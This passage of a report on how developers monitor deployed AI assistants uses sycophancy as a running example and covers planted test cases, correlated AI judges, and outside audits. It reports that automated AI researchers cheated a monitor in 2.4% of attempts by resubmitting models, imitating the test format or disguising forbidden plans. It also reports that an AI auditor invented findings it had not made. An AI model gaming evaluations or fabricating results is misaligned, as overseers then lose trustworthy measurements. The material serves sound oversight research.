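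A forecast can match the rate measured after release even when that rate is wrong, because the same AI judges score the replies before and after release. In the running example, the judge flags 1.09% of conversations when only 0.1% are bad. A simulation could predict the 1.09% exactly, and nobody would learn that most of the flags were false. People therefore need to label some of the simulated replies and some of the real ones.

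In April 2025, OpenAI would probably have had a warning if it had run a simulation that included a question about flattery. It had the conversations to replay, but its launch tests did not measure sycophancy.

### Finding out whether the change caused the improvement

Suppose the developer releases its retrained assistant and the estimate falls from 1,300 bad conversations a week to 500. The fall could be a coincidence. The OpenAI team found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because the company had changed the model's instructions while it was in use.

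An A/B test can show whether the change worked if it measures the right outcome. The developer randomly assigns users to the old or new version during the same weeks, and reviewers judge the conversations without knowing which version produced them. Shifts in the news or in users' interests then affect both groups alike. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.13% to 0.05%, reviewers would need to read about 22,000 random conversations from each group, or fewer if an AI judge helped to choose them. They should also record how often each version wrongly disputes a true statement. Thumbs ratings are worth collecting too, but the developer should not automatically treat a slight drop in approval as a failure if the answers have become more accurate.

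### AI systems that propose the fixes

AI can also help design the change. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an AI agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) then tested the idea on ten kinds of failure. One of these, giving in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth, was close to the running example.

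For each failure, five AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading earlier work, proposing ways to train a small model, trying them and sharing the results. A separate program scored the trained models and rejected any that had become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test that the AI researchers had never seen.

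The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the AI methods closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human ideas, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Sycophancy was harder, and the AI researchers closed only 23% and 29% of the gap in two runs that served as a baseline for testing parts of the system.

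The contest was uneven because the people could not see how their ideas performed and then improve them. The winning AI method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so its score probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, AI searches for promising methods, and people refine what it finds. An AI researcher costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers, so many failed attempts are affordable.

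A monitor found that the AI systems doing the research cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these cases, the AI resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it used training data that imitated the format of the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the human researchers note that their AI made little effort to avoid detection.

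The AI researchers also can't fix a failure until someone has noticed it and written a test for it, because without a test they have no score to improve. The three checks on general ability would not show whether a model had started contradicting users who were right, so the developer would have to add a test for this before letting an AI search for a fix.

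## Testing the oversight system itself

The developer notices only the failures that its judge flags or its reviewers recognise. If the judge in the running example missed half of the bad conversations instead of one in ten, the weekly counts could still look steady and a fix could still appear to work. Reading random unflagged conversations finds missed failures too slowly, so the developer needs faster ways to learn what the system misses.

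### Planting cases with known answers

The developer can test the judge by writing conversations in which an assistant confirms a false belief, adding them to the judge's queue, and counting how many the judge flags. If it flags 180 of 200, it catches about 90% of cases like these, give or take four percentage points. Nobody has to read a private conversation for this test, and the developer can remove the planted cases before calculating any rates.

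The catch rate measured on planted cases applies only to real cases that resemble them. About 900 of the judge's weekly flags are correct. If the judge catches 90% of real cases, there are about 1,000 real cases a week. If the planted cases were too blatant and it actually catches 60%, there are about 1,500.

In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) found hints of this problem. They planted errors in academic papers and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers. Each paper contained a misspelling, a claim with its meaning reversed (such as "robust" changed to "fragile") and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir". In the first 12 papers, the model found 9 of the 12 absurd phrases but only half of the misspellings and half of the reversed claims. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but a developer that planted only absurd phrases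 would have measured the highest detection rate.

In the other 48 papers, the model found 4 of 144 planted errors. It also reported errors that did not exist, such as a "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers and reasons for them. Parekh and colleagues blame the larger workload, but they gave the model these papers eight at a time, and it had done well on a batch of seven. The model had to fetch every paper from a web link, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have failed to open them. A text search would have exposed the invented findings. The developer could likewise require its judge to quote the passage behind each flag, then use software to check that the passage is in the conversation.

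A judge's score also depends on its instructions. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), two AI auditors found 30% and 32% of known rule violations in financial tasks. When their instructions named the rule, they found 83% and 93%. The study gives no false-alarm rates for these runs, so the auditors may also have flagged more tasks that broke no rule. The developer should test its judge with the exact instructions it uses every day, because a good score on false beliefs is weak evidence that the judge will catch a failure those instructions don't mention.

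Planted cases can help improve a judge as well as test it, but the same cases can't be used for both. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found few clear violations in its development data, so the researchers altered tasks and prompts to produce more. They used these artificial violations while building their automatic scanners and left them out of the final test.

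### Reviewing again without the first verdict

Real conversations have no known correct verdicts to check reviews against, so the developer can instead give some of the conversations to a second reviewer, who sees neither the first reviewer's verdict nor the AI's.

In the running example, reviewers read 500 flagged conversations, confirmed 41 and cleared 459. If a second reviewer rereads the 459, and an expert who settles the disagreements decides that 10 were real cases, the count rises to 51 and the estimated number of real cases among all the week's flags rises from 890 to about 1,110. But rereading only the cleared conversations can never lower the count. If the second reviewer also rereads the 41, and the expert rejects 6 of them, the count is 45 and the estimate is about 980. Rereading all 500 takes 25 hours.

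Two reviewers who share a misconception will still agree on the wrong verdict, and the expert will never see the conversation.

### Comparing two searches

Two searches of the same conversations can give an estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose an AI and a team of people search separately. The AI finds 60 real cases and the people find 40, of which 30 are the same, so together they have found 70. The AI found 30 of the people's 40 cases, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all cases, its 60 would be 75% of the total:

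total = 60 × 40 / 30 = 80

That leaves 10 cases that nobody found. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to estimate animal populations. With numbers this small, the estimate could be off by about 10 through chance alone.

The calculation assumes that a case the people found was no easier for the AI to find than any other case. In practice, some cases are probably easy for both to find and others hard for both. The table shows an invented set of 100 cases that would produce the same results.

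| Kind of case | Number | AI finds | People find | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 | 45 | 30 | 27 |
| Subtle | 50 | 15 | 10 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 40 | 30 |

The formula still gives 80, but the true total is 100, so the two searches have missed 30 cases instead of 10. People found mostly plain cases, which the AI is good at finding, so its 75% success on the cases people found exaggerates its overall success. If the developer could tell the two kinds apart, it could apply the formula to each and get 50 plus 50. It can't do this for cases that neither search ever finds, such as those in a language that neither the AI nor the people understand. Any number of these could exist without changing the estimate.

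The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap will be small if the AI is best at finding the cases that people miss. But when both searches are likely to miss the same subtle cases, the developer should treat 80 as a minimum.

A second search also adds less when it misses the same problems as the first. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's guide to working with AI, calculates that two independent tools that each catch 55% of defects will together catch about 80%. If they missed exactly the same defects, they would still catch only 55%.

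A second search by people is expensive when the behaviour is as rare as in the running example. Users' complaints would make a poor second search, because users rarely complain about an answer that agrees with them. A second AI judge would cost far less than people, but it would be useful only if it did not tend to miss the same cases as the first.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Planted cases and repeated searches test for failures that the developer has already defined. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. It builds on the Good–Turing estimator, which is also used for undiscovered species. The estimator divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If reviewers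 read 3,000 conversations and see six kinds of failure just once each, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is about 6 in 3,000, or 0.2%. At that rate, about 2,000 in a million conversations would contain a kind of failure missing from the developer's list.

A developer that recalculates this figure after every conversation and stops when it looks low enough will probably stop too early. Li, Hays and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They also extend the method to imperfect AI judges, with people supplying the true labels for some outputs. The limit covers only failures that somebody would recognise, so it leaves out flattery if the reviewers don't regard flattery as a failure.

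### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Judges from different companies might seem to be independent, but much of the evidence suggests otherwise. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are with a score they call CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that two models pick the same answer to a multiple-choice question. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. It must be subtracted from observed agreement because two accurate models will often agree by both being right.

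For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, they would both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so they would agree 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 would mean they agree no more often than unrelated models.

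Goel and colleagues then had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because models similar to a good judge tend to be accurate. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

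Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes on multiple-choice questions. The researchers have not shown why, and the result may not apply to conversations. If the trend holds, developers may come to depend more on AI judges as those judges become less independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a model judges another model's answers, mistakes they share can distort the marks. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging marks the answer as correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they failed to recognise correct answers to questions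 they would have got wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every combination of judge and model against known answers.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI judges favour related models when choosing the better of two answers. A judge from a strong model family can seem biased just because models in that family write good answers. The researchers avoided this problem by comparing how much support the same answers received from different judges. All four families they tested received more support from their own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Other panels gave a different result from a panel balanced across the families in 18.5% of comparisons.

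The order of the answers mattered more. When the researchers swapped the order, the judges changed their choice in 55.4% of cases. A developer comparing two versions of its assistant should therefore show the judges each pair of answers in both orders and include judges unrelated to the assistant.

### What mixing judges gains

The value of a panel depends on how strongly its members' mistakes are correlated:

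effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel did only slightly better than its best member on this task, and worse on the three others. By a rougher estimate, ten human labels were equivalent to between four and six independent ones.

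In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested whether mixing strong and weak models as judges helps. The judges had to pick the better answer in pairs from RewardBench, a general test of judges, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

| Panel | Effective votes on RewardBench | Majority correct on RewardBench | Majority correct on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
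| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| Those six and five small open models | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

Adding the small models doubled the number of effective votes but raised accuracy on RewardBench by only 1.5 points, and the three strongest models did better alone. The mixed panel did best on the safety pairs. Chance could explain differences this small, since the two tests had 400 and 300 pairs. Effective votes measure independence, and a weak judge can be independent because it makes mistakes that stronger judges don't. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found no significant gain on any of seven sets of judgments from replacing the best single judge with the median of several.

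Correlated mistakes also distort estimates made by comparing two searches. Suppose there are 1,000 bad conversations and two judges each find 600 of them, with a correlation of 0.56 between their misses, the figure for the three strongest models on RewardBench. Both would find about 494 of the same conversations. The formula that estimates the total from this overlap would give about 728, so the judges would appear to have missed only 22 when they had missed 294. Even a small search by people could help more than a third or fourth AI judge.

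### Whether the reviewer has learned anything

The developer also needs to test the review assistants that give people evidence and suggestions. Transluce co-founder Jacob Steinhardt proposed a test that scores such an assistant by how well its users can then answer questions about the model.

In the running example, the developer could give two groups of reviewers the same conversations and let only one group use the review assistant. Both groups would then predict how the model will respond to 50 new prompts, for instance whether it will still correct a user who objects to the first correction. The developer would run the model on those prompts to check the predictions. If reviewers with the assistant got 40 right on average and the others 30, the assistant would have helped them learn how the model behaves.

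Human answers may be an unreliable standard for these tests. Running the model again can't show whether a reply made a vulnerable person's delusion worse, so someone has to write the reference answers, and psychiatrists often disagree about such replies. An assistant that nudged its users towards the opinions of whoever wrote those answers would get a high score. Steinhardt lists how to evaluate these tools when human judgment is unreliable as an open question.

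Steinhardt also argues that a bad behaviour is often hard to find but much easier to recognise. For example, a reply that says antibiotics cure flu might take a search through millions of prompts to find but only a moment to check. The argument is less true of sycophancy, where much of the difficulty is deciding what counts. The developer could use his test for predictions that it can check by running the model, and report questions of judgment separately, along with how much the experts disagreed.

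### Letting outsiders ask the questions

When a developer designs and runs all these tests itself, everyone else has to trust its results. In 2026, Anthropic tried giving outsiders a larger role. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, each designed a study of how people use Claude. For each group, Anthropic used Clio to apply the group's questions to about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The groups received counts and descriptions of clusters but never saw the conversations.

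The groups' agreements allowed them to publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only for user privacy, confidential information, research accuracy, and details that might help people break its rules. It asked for some corrections to how the groups described its tool. It also published the data the groups received so others can reanalyse it.

The Stanford group reported that people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. That figure depends on how Claude interpreted the group's question, and nobody can check its categories against the conversations. Anthropic says its own staff revise their questions over several weeks to fix bad wording. The outside groups couldn't do this on real conversations because every new set of results would have needed another privacy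 review.

METR's study relied on Claude's guesses about how long programming tasks would have taken without AI. To check Claude's ability to make them, METR compared guesses of this kind with known times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. This is evidence that Claude can make the judgment, but not that it judged the conversations in METR's study correctly.

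Anthropic also set limits on the privacy audit by Imperial College London. It defined the attacker as a competent outsider working from public material, and gave the auditors $1,000 in Claude credits with an offer of more. The auditors failed to identify any user, which is reassuring about that kind of attacker. They did not examine whether the clusters described the conversations accurately.

Anthropic kept considerable control over the rest of the pilot. It chose groups it already knew and trusted, helped them rewrite their questions, paid for and ran the analysis, and had the final say over which data to share. In each study, it altered or removed about 2–3% of the clusters it reviewed, which covered 3–4% of conversations, and told the researchers why. It says it withheld descriptions of misuse only where they explained how users had got around its safeguards. In the Oxford study, it withheld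 all the results of one question with suspect wording. That decision may well have been right, but outsiders can't verify it.

The groups could therefore choose their questions and publish their conclusions independently, but they could not independently check Claude's reading of the conversations. In a future round, each group could write several hundred artificial conversations with known answers, and Anthropic could mix them into the sample. The groups would then learn how often Claude misread the artificial conversations, without seeing anyone's private messages.

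### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Providers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

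Awareness may not be enough, since the crowd workers in the experiments by Jain and colleagues still followed wrong verdicts after reading a warning about misleading output. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company would need tests like those above to show that its overseers are effective.

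According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A general chat assistant does not count as high-risk just because it has many users, so Article 14 might not apply to the invented assistant unless someone used it for one of the listed purposes.

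### Records for an outside assessor

An outside assessor would need enough information to recalculate the developer's figures and trace its decisions.

| Record | What the assessor could check |
|---|---|
| How the developer drew and weighted each sample, and which users it left out | Whether the rates describe all users |
| Every version of the rubric, with dates and reasons for changes | Whether new wording caused a rise or fall |
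| The judge's model version, its full instructions and its scores on a stored set of conversations | Whether the judge has changed |
| Every judge's and reviewer's verdict on each conversation, including verdicts that reviewers gave before seeing the AI's | Whether they share mistakes, and whether reviewers over-rely on the AI |
| The planted cases, their authors and all the results | What the judge misses, and whether the planted cases were realistic |
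| Second reviews, and how the developer settled disagreements | How reliable the human labels are |
| Testers' warnings, alarms and release decisions, with the names of those who decided | Whether anyone acted on what the system found |
| Forecasts made before each release, and the rates measured afterwards | Whether changes to the model worked |
| Anything the company withheld, with its reasons | Whether the gaps could change the conclusions |

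The individual verdicts are especially important because overall scores don't show whether judges make the same mistakes. Two judges that are each wrong on 10% of conversations could be wrong on the same 10%, or never wrong on the same conversation. Goel and colleagues therefore urge researchers to publish models' answers to each question alongside their total scores.

The developer could hand over most of these records without the text of any conversation, by giving each one a random number. But the assessor can't tell from numbered verdicts whether a conversation was really bad. To check that, the assessor would have to read a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations from users who had agreed to human review, inside the company's restricted environment. The assessor, not the company, would need to draw that sample.
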